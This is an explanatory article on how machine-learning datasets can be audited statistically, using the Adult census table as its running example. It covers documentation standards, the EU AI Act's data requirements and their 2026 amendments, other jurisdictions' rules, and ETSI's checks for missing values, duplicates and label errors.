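# Statistical audits of machine-learning datasets: what regulators and benchmark maintainers could require

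## What a dataset audit is

A dataset audit is a documented set of measurements on a dataset used to train or test a machine-learning system. The measurements are made for a stated use, and another party can repeat them. Their purpose is to find anything in the data that would make the system's results, or explanations of those results, unreliable. Each measurement is called a *diagnostic* and consists of a formula, its result on the dataset, and a statement of how uncertain that result is.

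### Features, labels and the Adult dataset

Adult, a table of US census data, illustrates the basic terms. Each row describes one person. Fourteen columns hold the *features*, or input variables: age, type of employer, a survey weight, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, family relationship, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly working hours and native country. Another column holds the *label*, the answer that a model should learn to predict, which in this case is whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

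A model is a program that turns features into a predicted label. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels in the *training set* as closely as possible. The developer then scores the model on a *test set*, rows not used in training, to estimate how well it would perform on new people. Adult has 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows. Developers usually also want a *validation set* for choosing among versions of a model, because choosing the version with the best test score starts to fit the model to the test set. Adult doesn't include a validation set, so its users take one from the training rows.

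Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi donated the Adult table to a public archive, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, in April 1996. According to the archive's page, *Adult* (1996), Becker took the records from the "1994 Census database" and kept people over 16 who had some working hours and an income above $100. That description does not identify which of the Census Bureau's several data products he used, so Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) had to infer the source from the rows. In *Retiring Adult*, they searched more than 400 candidate variables in the 1994 Current Population Survey and found exact matches for 13 of Adult's 15 columns. By then the table had appeared in more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness alone.

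Adult is useful for showing how a diagnostic works because it is small and public, and researchers know many of its faults. However, it is not evidence about current systems. Its survey responses date from 1994, when the median US income was $26,000 and $50,000 was the 76th percentile. After three decades of inflation and wage growth, $50,000 is now at a much lower percentile. Predicting income from such features was an odd task even in 1994, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, describes it as contrived and of little social use.

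### Why a model can score well on flawed data

Test sets usually come from the same collection as training sets, so they share its faults. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes, in discussing the Adult dataset, that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys. Adult labels people by whether they earn more than $50,000, so someone who earned $55,000 but reported $48,000 has the wrong label. These errors appear in both the training and test sets, and a model that learns the pattern of under-reporting scores higher on the test. The score measures agreement with the recorded answers, so it can be high even when many of those answers are false.

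Unbalanced labels can also make a model look better than it is. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple standard model, on Adult and found it 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women. But $50,000 was at the 89th percentile of women's incomes, so a program that predicted an income below that for every woman would be right almost nine times in ten. The higher accuracy on women therefore doesn't show that the model works especially well for them.

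A current case from medicine has more at stake. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues examined two large tables on Kaggle, a website for data competitions and data sharing. Researchers had used the tables to build models that predict stroke and diabetes, in 124 published papers according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). Neither table came with a clear account of its origin. The tables met none of nine provenance criteria in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for prediction models, and journals have retracted seven articles that used them, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university that publicised the study. The stroke table was still online in late July 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*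 (2026), which reports the removal of a different stroke dataset. In a new preprint, researchers had just defended their use of the table that remained online on the ground that it was "widely adopted".

### Documentation and measurement

The stroke table lacks documentation, which is a record of who collected the data, how and why. Measurement concerns what the data contain, so an analyst can compute any statistic from the table's columns and still not learn which hospital the patients attended or whether the data came from real patients.

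The current practice of documenting datasets dates from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover, in order, why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and how it is used, distributed and maintained. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers and did not want software to fill in the sheet, because they hoped that answering would make creators think.

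Other researchers proposed data statements for language data and "nutrition labels" for datasets in the same year. Model cards followed in 2019 and data cards in 2022. All of these produce mainly prose. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) points out that such prose takes a lot of work to write and is hard to reuse at scale. Croissant, a format from 2024, puts similar information into fields that software can read. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, already required a Croissant file with each dataset submission. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) extended this requirement to fields on limitations, likely biases and intended use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would go further and require a datasheet for every training dataset admitted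 to a registry.

Dataset documentation is often missing or incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for datasets. The cards covered under a third of the 24,065 datasets on the hub as of March 2023, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. The 602 dataset papers that Arda and colleagues processed covered 64% of Croissant's 30 fields on average. (A language model extracted the entries, and people checked them for only 102 of the papers.) More than 90% of the papers discuss limitations and intended uses, but fewer than a quarter describe missing data and fewer than a quarter explain how the authors filled in missing values, which are the facts an auditor would want first.

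Even complete documentation would not show that the data are sound. Gebru and colleagues wrote that they did not intend a datasheet to verify or prove a dataset's composition. The analogy with electronics is weakest here. In electronics, standards bodies specify tests for a component, and manufacturers report the results in its datasheet. Dataset creators adopted the datasheet without any agreed tests.

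An audit examines the data itself, which can have problems even when the documentation and links are in order. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets one language at a time. One hate-speech dataset had a full data statement and had recruited its annotators, the people who assign the labels, with unusual care. Yet the annotators' agreement on its Swahili material had a kappa of 0.13, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The dataset's creators had reported this figure themselves. Another dataset's paper described 986 items in Hausa, but the public release held 300. The link worked and the dataset card displayed normally, so only counting the items could reveal the shortfall. The automated report that NeurIPS (2026) gives its reviewers checks links, hosting and the presence of metadata, but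 reviewers have to judge for themselves whether the data is sound.

Mbodji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIEVE*, a proposal for certifying datasets of computer code, want measurements in place of narrative cards. Someone names a property, such as "this program builds", and a tolerance, say 0.5% failures. Checkers then test randomly drawn items. After each one, a formula updates a lower limit L and an upper limit U for the true failure rate p, such that

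Pr(L ≤ p ≤ U at every sample size) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ at 0.05, the limits hold with at least 95% probability no matter how often the checkers look or when they stop. The dataset passes once U is at or below the tolerance. In the paper's worked example, 7 failures in 2,500 items give an upper limit of 0.48% and a pass. However, the paper's stated bound gives about 0.83% for those counts, which would leave the check undecided. This is a small slip in an early proposal, and any reader with the counts and the formula can catch it, which is an advantage of measurement over prose.

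### Three kinds of diagnostic

*Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) defines a data measurement as something an analyst calculates from the data's own composition, generally without knowing the true answers. An audit needs these measurements and some others. It helps to sort diagnostics by what the auditor must have to run them, because that largely determines how much they cost and who can check the result.

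*Data-only diagnostics* require only the dataset. One example is the number of people in Adult with no recorded occupation. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from the European standards body ETSI, gives this as 1,843 of the 32,561 people in the training set. The calculation takes a computer less than a second, and anyone who has the file can reproduce the number if the auditor has written down what counts as missing. Anyone can therefore check a public dataset, but a company may be the only one able to check its private training data.

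*Outside-reference diagnostics* compare the data with an external reference, such as true values or population figures. ETSI observes that checking whether Adult's income labels are correct would require a source such as tax records, which public datasets rarely come with. Computing the error rate would be trivial, and nearly all the effort would go into getting the reference. Only people with access to the reference can repeat the work, and probably nobody can for Adult, because the table contains no names. Population figures are often easier to get. Ding and colleagues used public survey files to locate the $50,000 line in the 1994 income distribution, and another team could repeat this with some tedious matching.

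*Model-based diagnostics* require the auditor to train a model on the data. One example is the accuracy gap between women and everyone in the Adult dataset. Another is any test of feature attributions, the scores that methods such as SHAP give each feature for its influence on a model's output. Researchers who study how to choose algorithms have long used similar diagnostics. *Characterizing classification datasets* (2018), a survey of their methods, lists "landmarking", which describes a dataset by how well simple, fast algorithms do on it.

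But the result depends on the model as well as the data. University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, which preserves the original documentation, lists the test errors of sixteen algorithm set-ups from the 1990s, ranging from 14.05% to 21.42% on the same rows. An auditor therefore has to fix a *reference model*, one trained only for the audit, and publish its code, settings and random seed along with the result. Training takes seconds or minutes on a table like Adult, but on a web-scale text collection it can cost more than most outside auditors could pay. The developer under audit may then be the only party able to repeat the diagnostic.

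### Who asks for an audit

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes evidence that a developer discloses, such as a datasheet, from evidence that auditors gather themselves through access to the data or the model. With disclosure alone, the auditor has to trust that the documents are correct. How much access auditors can get, and what they want it for, depends on who they are.

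A regulator acts for people who had no say in the choice of data, such as loan applicants. It can compel access where the law allows. Because it must impose the same demand on many firms, it needs diagnostics that are cheap, comparable and hard to dispute. A certifier checks a system against a fixed specification and must either pass or fail it, so it needs thresholds. Benbouzid and colleagues note that third-party audits are costly but inspire more trust, especially when they lead to a recognised certificate. They also found a lack of standard specifications for assessing the risks of machine-learning systems.

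A buyer has the narrower concern of whether the data suit one particular product, and can write access into the contract and keep the findings private. Cost matters to a buyer, but comparability with other datasets hardly does. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute fits this position, since it advises judging data by fitness for purpose and expecting to pay more for any quality beyond the target.

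Someone who maintains a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models, cares mostly about the test set and whether differences in scores are meaningful. NeurIPS accordingly tells reviewers to ask what claims a dataset can support and under which assumptions. The maintainer usually has full access to the data and often built the benchmark too, so outsiders have reason to want the checks repeated. Mbodji and colleagues describe a scheme for this in which a sponsor pays for the audit, a public random seed determines which items are checked, users of the dataset run the checks, and separate arbiters reproduce the results. The users may then challenge those results.

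## What laws and standards ask of datasets

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains some of the most detailed legal rules on training and test data. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state. Its data requirements cover only "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. The first consists of stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The second consists of products, and safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

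Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the bank is the deployer and the seller is the provider. If a provider trained such a model on Adult, the census table from the previous section, the data would fail in ways that are easy to see.

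### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers training, validation and test sets. For a system that involves no training, such as a set of hand-written rules, it covers only the test data. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a provider's data practices must cover matters including design choices, the origin of the data, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data measure. The provider must also assess whether it has enough suitable data, examine the data for possible biases and take measures against them, and identify any gaps that prevent compliance.

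The Adult credit scorer would have difficulty meeting several of these requirements, even without a statistical test. Adult's documentation leaves the exact source of its rows unclear. A lender wants to predict whether a person will repay, but the label records income, and no column covers debts or past repayments. Article 10 also requires data to reflect the geographical and social setting in which deployers will use the system, and Adult describes Americans in 1994.

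Other parts of the article call for measurement. Datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system.

| Wording in Article 10 | What a provider would have to measure | What the wording leaves open |
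|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently representative | Make-up of the data compared with the people the system will affect | Which groups to compare, and how large a difference is acceptable |
| Free of errors | Share of wrong values or labels, judged against a trusted source | How many errors may remain |
| Complete | Share of missing values, and kinds of people or cases that are absent | How much may be missing |
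| Appropriate statistical properties | Not specified | Which properties count, and what makes them appropriate |
| Possible biases | Differences between groups in the data or in a model's results | Which groups and differences to examine |
| Quantity of data | Number of examples, overall and for each group | How many are enough |

Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for any of these. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required datasets to be free of errors and complete, without qualification. Hardly any real dataset could meet that requirement, and the final text added "to the best extent possible". The short summary at the top of the Commission's page still describes the datasets as "free of errors", although the page states that its summaries are not legally binding.

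A single number would be hard to defend, because the Act covers such different systems. If 2% of the labels were wrong, the effect might be small in a system that sorts job applications for a human reader and serious in one that detects tumours in scans. But without a number, compliance is hard to judge. In Adult's training set, 5.7% of people have no recorded occupation. A provider could argue that no better data existed, and an authority could reply that the provider should have collected some. Both arguments fit the Act's wording, and the percentage alone could not settle the matter.

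Article 10 also lets a provider meet the requirements with a combination of datasets. If one dataset contains too few older applicants, another can make up the shortage. An auditor therefore can't conclude from gaps in one dataset alone that the provider has broken the law. The audit has to cover all the data that went into the system, in the proportions the provider used.

The bias requirement puts special weight on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them loans. If a model wrongly rejects people from one district, the lender collects no repayment records that would reveal the mistake. The next training set contains only accepted borrowers, and a model trained on it is likely to repeat the error. The lender would need information about the people it rejected, because measuring the accepted borrowers more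 carefully would not help. It could get this from a credit bureau that can see whether those people repaid loans elsewhere.

### What providers must write down

Under Article 11, a provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and Annex IV lists the contents. The European Parliament and Council (2024) included "datasheets" in that list, six years after Gebru and colleagues proposed them. The datasheets must cover the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. The passage mentions only one statistical technique, outlier detection, as an example of a cleaning method. A provider could probably satisfy this requirement almost entirely in prose.

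Another item in Annex IV comes closer to an audit. The provider must describe its test data and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. The provider still chooses the metrics, and according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the whole list applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

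Small firms may give the same information on a simplified form that the Commission must design. Certification bodies must accept it, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The 2026 amendment extended the option to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized. Since most EU companies are small or medium-sized, the form's design could affect everyday practice more than Annex IV does. Many firms will count missing values if the form has a box for the number, but will write a paragraph if it has only a box for "description of the data".

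Article 11 also lets the Commission amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, so it could add particular dataset measurements to the required documentation without a full new law. Parliament or the Council could block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Providers would then have to report a statistic, but Annex IV governs documentation, so it would be a poor place to set a pass mark.

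### What deployers learn about accuracy and data

A deployer receives less information than an authority does. The European Commission's *Article 13* page says that the instructions accompanying a high-risk system must state its level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could change it. The instructions must include performance on specific groups and information about the training, validation and test data only "when appropriate". They must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs "where applicable".

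These conditions matter because an overall figure can hide how a model performs on particular groups. If the provider of the Adult model reported only overall accuracy, the deployer could not see how the model performs on women, or how much of that result comes from the small number of high earners among them. A provider that left out the group figures would have to argue that they were not appropriate, which would be difficult for a credit scorer, but the deployer might never know which figures to ask for.

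Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. It sets no metric or minimum, but directs the Commission to work with organisations such as metrology institutes, which maintain measurement standards, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Providers must also guard, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to change how the model behaves.

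### Who can look at the data

Article 74 addresses the problem, raised in the previous section, that a company may be the only party able to check its private data. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to the training, validation and test sets. Access must be relevant and necessary to the authority's task, and can be provided remotely through software. An authority can count missing values itself or compare the data with census figures, instead of relying on the provider's report.

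Source code is harder to get. An authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and show that it could not settle the question with tests based on the data and documentation. It therefore has to examine the data first, which favours measurements it can make from the dataset alone. To repeat a model-based diagnostic, the authority may also have to reproduce the provider's training procedure or train its own reference model.

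The authority depends on the sector. For a bank's credit scorer it is normally the national financial supervisor, and for many police and border systems it is a data protection authority. Article 74 applies confidentiality rules to whatever these authorities obtain, so one may find a serious fault in a dataset without the public seeing the measurement.

These checks mostly happen after a system is on the market. Before that, the provider of a credit-scoring or hiring system assesses its own compliance. Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, currently involve an outside assessment body. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Compliance for most Annex III systems therefore depends largely on the threat of a later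 inspection rather than on outside certification.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is about people's right to an explanation, but it also affects what a dataset audit should test. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person may ask a deployer to explain certain decisions based on the output of an Annex III system. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

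The article requires a reason but does not mention a statistic or require the reason to be stable. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that the main element in its decision was her occupation, but with an equally accurate model, retrained on the same data with a different random seed, the main element would have been her working hours. The first explanation might be faithful to the model the bank used. It is less clear whether it is "meaningful" to the applicant, since she may change jobs because of it.

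The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, and the 2026 amendment did not change that date. But providers do not yet have to give deployers the information that Article 13 requires. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the main duties begin, unless the design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, that exemption covers the duty to explain, so the right may have little practical force for now.

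### What changed in July 2026

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties in Articles 10, 11, 13 and 15 start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

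The amendment changed when the duty under Article 10 begins and which systems it covers, but kept the article's central wording. A provider still has to examine its data for bias, and the data still need "appropriate statistical properties".

Systems that reach the market before the deadline may remain exempt from the new requirements for a long time. If a provider lawfully sold or supplied at least one unit of a given type and model before that date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Neither the article nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining, so it is uncertain whether a provider could retrain the same model on new data and remain exempt. This is a large gap for dataset audits, because new data can change a model's behaviour without changing its design. Systems intended for public authorities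 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The rules for products may also become less uniform. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and Articles 9 to 15 may then apply to those products only in part. The data duties for a medical device could therefore be set partly by medical-device law. Machinery has moved out of the main regime altogether, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028.

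#### Sensitive data for bias checks

A provider usually needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. EU data protection law restricts the use of such "special categories" of data, which also include health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. With a table like Adult, a provider could compare men and women under the ordinary rules but would need a special legal basis to use the race column.

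Article 10(5) of the original Act gave that basis to providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council replaced it with a new Article 4a, on "processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction", which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a permits but does not require them to look for bias. It is already in force, so firms can use it to prepare for the 2027 deadline. Older guides use the old numbering. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), for example, quotes the version of Article 10 that refers to "paragraphs 2 to 5".

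Anyone who relies on Article 4a must show that the processing is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the task.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the firm documents that access.
- No other party receives the sensitive data or gains access to it.
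- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The firm's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

These conditions protect people whose data could be used to harm them, but they also make it harder for another party to repeat an audit. The firm can't simply give an outside auditor the file with the race column, and once it deletes the data, even the firm can't run the comparison again. An auditor might be able to work under contract on the firm's own machines, though Article 4a does not address this. The practical answer is to keep the group counts, error rates, code and margins of uncertainty, as long as they don't identify anyone. A later reviewer could then check the arithmetic, but would have to trust that the firm had recorded each person's group correctly.

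### Standards that could supply the detail

The AI Act, like much European product law, leaves technical detail to standards. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard on some part of the law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow it receive a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that they comply with the requirements it covers. A firm may take another approach, but Annex IV then requires it to describe that approach in detail.

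JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI standards, three of which concern datasets. The draft prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of datasets and is the closest match to Article 10. The draft prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. The prefix "prEN" marks a European standard that is still in draft. EN 18286 covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its work in order. CEN and CENELEC released a draft of it for public comment in October 2025, before the other two.

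A quality management standard can't replace a dataset standard. An assessor applying a quality management standard would check whether the firm has a procedure for collecting, labelling and storing data, and whether staff follow it. A firm could pass even if its procedure produced an unrepresentative dataset. This makes prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 more important to anyone who wants a common set of measurements.

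The EN ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data quality for analytics and machine learning, already defines much of the vocabulary. Part 1 covers terms and concepts, Part 2 covers measures, and later parts cover management, processes and governance. Part 2 is the most useful for an audit. It defines properties such as balance, diversity and representativeness and gives ways to calculate them, but users must decide what values are good enough. European adoption of an international standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission also cites the standard for that purpose.

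CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2025) draws on that second part. The 64-page document is meant to help organisations define quality metrics for their datasets and prepare documentation for assessment. It is a technical report, which offers information but sets no requirements, so following it doesn't give a firm the legal protection that following a harmonised standard would. The same is true of ETSI's report on data quality metrics, whose measurements the next section uses.

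Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the 2026 amendment allows this only if standards or equivalent Commission specifications cover all the AI requirements and the manufacturer has applied them. If the dataset standard is late, a manufacturer could therefore have to pay for an outside assessment, even if standards exist for everything else.

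The process of writing standards has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the matter on 27 November 2026. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns the Commission's responsibility for the organisations that develop these standards. Such requests are not binding, but this one addresses a real problem. If a committee decided that 3% of labels could be wrong, the figure would carry legal weight across the EU, and people affected by the systems would have good reason to ask who proposed it and on what evidence. Many standards must also be bought, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

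The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. These could include worked examples without setting a universal threshold. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has taken this approach at national level. In December 2025 it released sixteen practical guides developed from a pilot programme with companies, including one on data and data governance. The guides are advisory, and a firm that follows them gets no presumption of conformity.

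### Rules outside the EU

New York City has a much narrower law that does require a specific statistic. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group:

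impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30 of 200 women and 60 of 300 men, the selection rates are 15% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

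The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The ratio also measures the tool's results rather than its training data, so a low value shows that groups fare differently but not whether the cause is the labels, the choice of features or the pool of applicants. Even so, the formula makes results comparable between employers and lets anyone with the counts check the division, neither of which Article 10 currently does.

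Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons in a points-based scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

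The choice between these methods can change the answer. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 12 for time in her job. Among people just above the pass mark, the averages are 24 and 20, so her largest shortfall is in time in her job. Among all applicants, the averages are 35 and 22, so her largest shortfall is in income. Both answers are acceptable under the commentary. The explanation therefore depends on which dataset supplies the averages, and an auditor would need to know which one the lender used.

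The US Food and Drug Administration addresses data in more detail in non-binding draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI, issued in January 2025. The draft advises manufacturers to describe where their data came from, show how well the data represent the intended patients, and keep test data independent of training data. It also recommends reporting performance for relevant patient groups with confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is. The intervals are especially useful for small groups. If a device is right on 18 of 20 patients from one group, its measured accuracy is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. Articles 10, 13 and 15 of the AI Act do not expressly require such intervals.

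Japan relies on voluntary guidance. Its 2025 law on promoting AI has no fines for companies that neglect data quality, and the data quality guidebook from its AI Safety Institute lets organisations set targets that suit their purposes. A company can adapt this approach to almost any dataset. But two companies that follow it may measure different things, and a customer who wants to compare their datasets would have to specify the measurements in a contract.

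## Checking missing values, duplicates, labels and coverage

The first pass of an audit looks for blank cells, repeated rows, wrong labels and absent groups of people. In May 2026 ETSI published formulas for most of these checks in a technical report, TR 104 180. It defines 18 data quality metrics and applies eight of them to Adult. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* sorts the metrics into four groups, which break down roughly as follows:

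- *Basic quality:* completeness, accuracy, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, redundancy, precision, reliability, label quality and coverage.
- *Usability:* availability, timeliness, lineage and traceability.
- *Fairness:* representation bias and measurement bias.
- *Privacy:* anonymity and confidentiality.

Some of these measures overlap. Redundancy and uniqueness use the same formula for duplicate rows, and lineage and traceability both measure the share of important data elements with a documented history. Integrity is the average of completeness, accuracy and consistency.

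The table gives ETSI's formulas for the five checks most useful in a first pass, and its results on Adult's 32,561 training rows.

| Check | Formula | Result on Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Filled cells ÷ (rows × required columns) | 99.1% |
| Duplicates | (Rows − unique rows) ÷ rows | 24 pairs, or 0.07% |
| Label quality | Labels that match a trusted answer ÷ labels checked | 100% of 153 |
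| Coverage | Categories present ÷ categories required | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| k-anonymity | k = size of the smallest group of people with the same identifying details; risk = 1 ÷ k | k = 1, risk 100% |

Apart from the last one, these results look excellent. But a badly flawed dataset could get the same scores.

### Missing values

Adult marks missing values with a question mark, so software that counts only empty cells would report 100% completeness. ETSI counted 4,262 question marks in 455,854 cells, all in the columns for type of employer, occupation and native country. The score of 99.1% includes eleven columns with no gaps, and completeness over the three affected columns is 95.6%. Completeness is lower still when measured by whole rows. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) reports 2,399 training rows with at least one missing value, so only 92.6% of rows are complete.

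The number of incomplete rows matters because researchers often delete them. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) removed 3,620 of the 48,842 people in the combined training and test sets. If values are *missing completely at random*, meaning that the chance of a gap is unrelated to the person, deletion only reduces the sample size. Adult's values are not missing in this way. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) reports that about 6% of people lack both a type of employer and an occupation, far more than chance would produce.

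The share of rows with missing values also varies with income and race. Schelter and colleagues found that 24% of people with complete rows were high earners, compared with 14% of people with incomplete rows. These figures imply that about 8% of low earners have a missing value but only 4% of high earners do, so deleting incomplete rows removes low earners at about twice the rate. Native country is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people.

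To be informative, a completeness check would therefore give a missing rate for each column, within each group and each label:

missing rate = people in the group with no value in the column ÷ people in the group.

The auditor would report counts as well as rates and point out the largest differences. Native country is missing for only 1.8% of people overall, but the rate differs fourfold by race.

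Missing values that are spread unevenly across groups don't always harm a model's results. Schelter and colleagues trained models on the Adult dataset in 530 runs, deleting the incomplete rows in some and filling the gaps in others. Filling the gaps made no significant difference to the ratio between the two racial groups' rates of favourable predictions. The models were more accurate on the incomplete rows, probably because more of the people in those rows were low earners, who are easier to predict. An auditor can use a breakdown by group to decide where to look for harm, but still has to test for it.

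Some gaps are also legitimate. Someone who has never worked has no occupation to record, and ETSI notes that a useful completeness check must separate such cases from lost data. Other gaps are hidden because, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, the Census Bureau filled in some missing answers before it released the data. The 99.1% therefore includes some estimates as well as answers people gave. An auditor could separate the two only if each estimate were marked, and Adult has no column for this.

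### Duplicates

Adult has no column that identifies a person, so ETSI treated two rows as duplicates only if they matched in every column. Some of the 24 pairs could describe two different people, although their matching survey weights make this less likely.

The share of duplicates depends heavily on which columns have to match. In one of ETSI's examples, a contact list with five entries, 40% of the list is duplicate if entries only need to share an email address, but 20% if the name and phone number must also match. An audit should therefore list the columns compared and preferably report results for more than one set of columns.

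Exact matching also misses copies with small differences, such as two scans of the same page. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to test document classifiers. They found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A simple text classifier scored 88.9% on the full test set but 84.7% after they removed those pages.

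Duplicates within a training set give some examples extra weight. Duplicates across the training and test sets are usually worse, because a model can get the test copy right by memorising the training copy. ETSI checked only Adult's training file for duplicates. A better check would also compare that file with the test file. For text or image datasets, it would also state how similar two items must be to count as duplicates.

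### Wrong labels

Wrong labels probably deserve more of an auditor's time than missing values. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) describes a search for the most damaging ways to corrupt a dataset. In tests that included the Adult dataset, label errors and biased selection of rows lowered models' performance more than an equal amount of missing values did. These were worst cases, so ordinary errors may do less damage.

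ETSI's formula for label quality requires trusted answers, which Adult lacks. ETSI instead checked whether everyone with capital gains above $50,000 had the high-income label. This rule applied to 153 people, or 0.47% of the training set, and all of them passed. These people are among the easiest in the table to label, and the check doesn't cover the other 99.5%, including everyone close to the $50,000 line. Even if the 153 people were a random sample, finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. It would be fairer to record Adult's label quality as "not measured" than as 100%.

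ETSI's consistency check has a similar weakness. One of its two rules concerns the employment of people under 17, but the youngest person in the Adult dataset is 17, so no row could have broken it. An audit should state how many rows each rule applied to.

#### Estimating the error rate from a sample

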